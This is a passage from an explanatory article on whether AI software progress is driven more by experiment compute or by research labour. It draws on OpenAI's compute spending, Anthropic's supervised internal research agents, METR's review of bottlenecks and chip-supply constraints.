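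The weights depend on the cost of one more unit of compute. Under the first equation, a lab that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's weight. OpenAI spent $4.5 billion on compute for experiments in 2024, which would imply about $5.5 billion for research labour, or $2.75 million for each of 2,000 researchers. If it actually spent less on labour, compute should have a higher weight, which would leave even less credit for AI.

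This inference works only if the lab can buy as many chips as it wants at the going price. During a shortage, an extra chip is worth more to the lab than it costs, so spending understates compute's weight. If the lab has ordered too many chips, spending overstates it. The weights can also change as labour becomes abundant. With an elasticity of 0.5 and 12 times the labour, labour's weight falls from 0.55 to 0.09, and almost all further progress depends on experiment compute.

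The speed of reallocation matters because a lab can respond to more productive researchers by giving them more chips, but it has a limited number to move. If OpenAI had shifted all the chips it used for serving and final training runs in 2024 to experiments, its experiment compute would have risen only 1.5-fold. By the first equation, progress would have been about 20 percent faster, and OpenAI would have been unable to serve its customers. Any larger increase has to come from new chips, which take time to arrive.

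The contributions of AI and experiment compute are also hard to separate because each makes the other more useful. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement but now try far more ideas. Those extra experiments depended on AI to set them up and on chips to run them.

### When research labour runs on chips

AI systems that do research need chips themselves. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. By Anthropic's own index of research automation, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work that month, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

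The production function counts the agents' work as labour, but that work uses Anthropic's compute. So even if AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, some of that 80 percent is due to the chips that ran the agents. Anthropic's share filing doesn't separate the chips' contribution from the agents'.

Software progress would depend even more on hardware if AI did all the research. If agents supplied all the labour and their output were proportional to the chips they run on, doubling a lab's chips would double both L and X, and so double the pace of progress. With a fixed number of human researchers and no agents, doubling the chips would multiply the pace by only 1.37. But better models and serving software would also get more research labour from the lab's existing chips, so progress could speed up without new hardware.

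Anthropic says Claude doesn't yet work fully autonomously in any part of the company's R&D that the index covers. METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. However, it isn't confident in this result, and its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the review.

Chip supply could eventually become the limit. Anthropic and OpenAI have expanded their compute faster than the world's total compute has grown, partly by taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI expects this could tie their growth more closely to total chip production within a few years. If the labs' experiments and agents both run on those chips, a slowdown in hardware growth could also slow the search for better methods.
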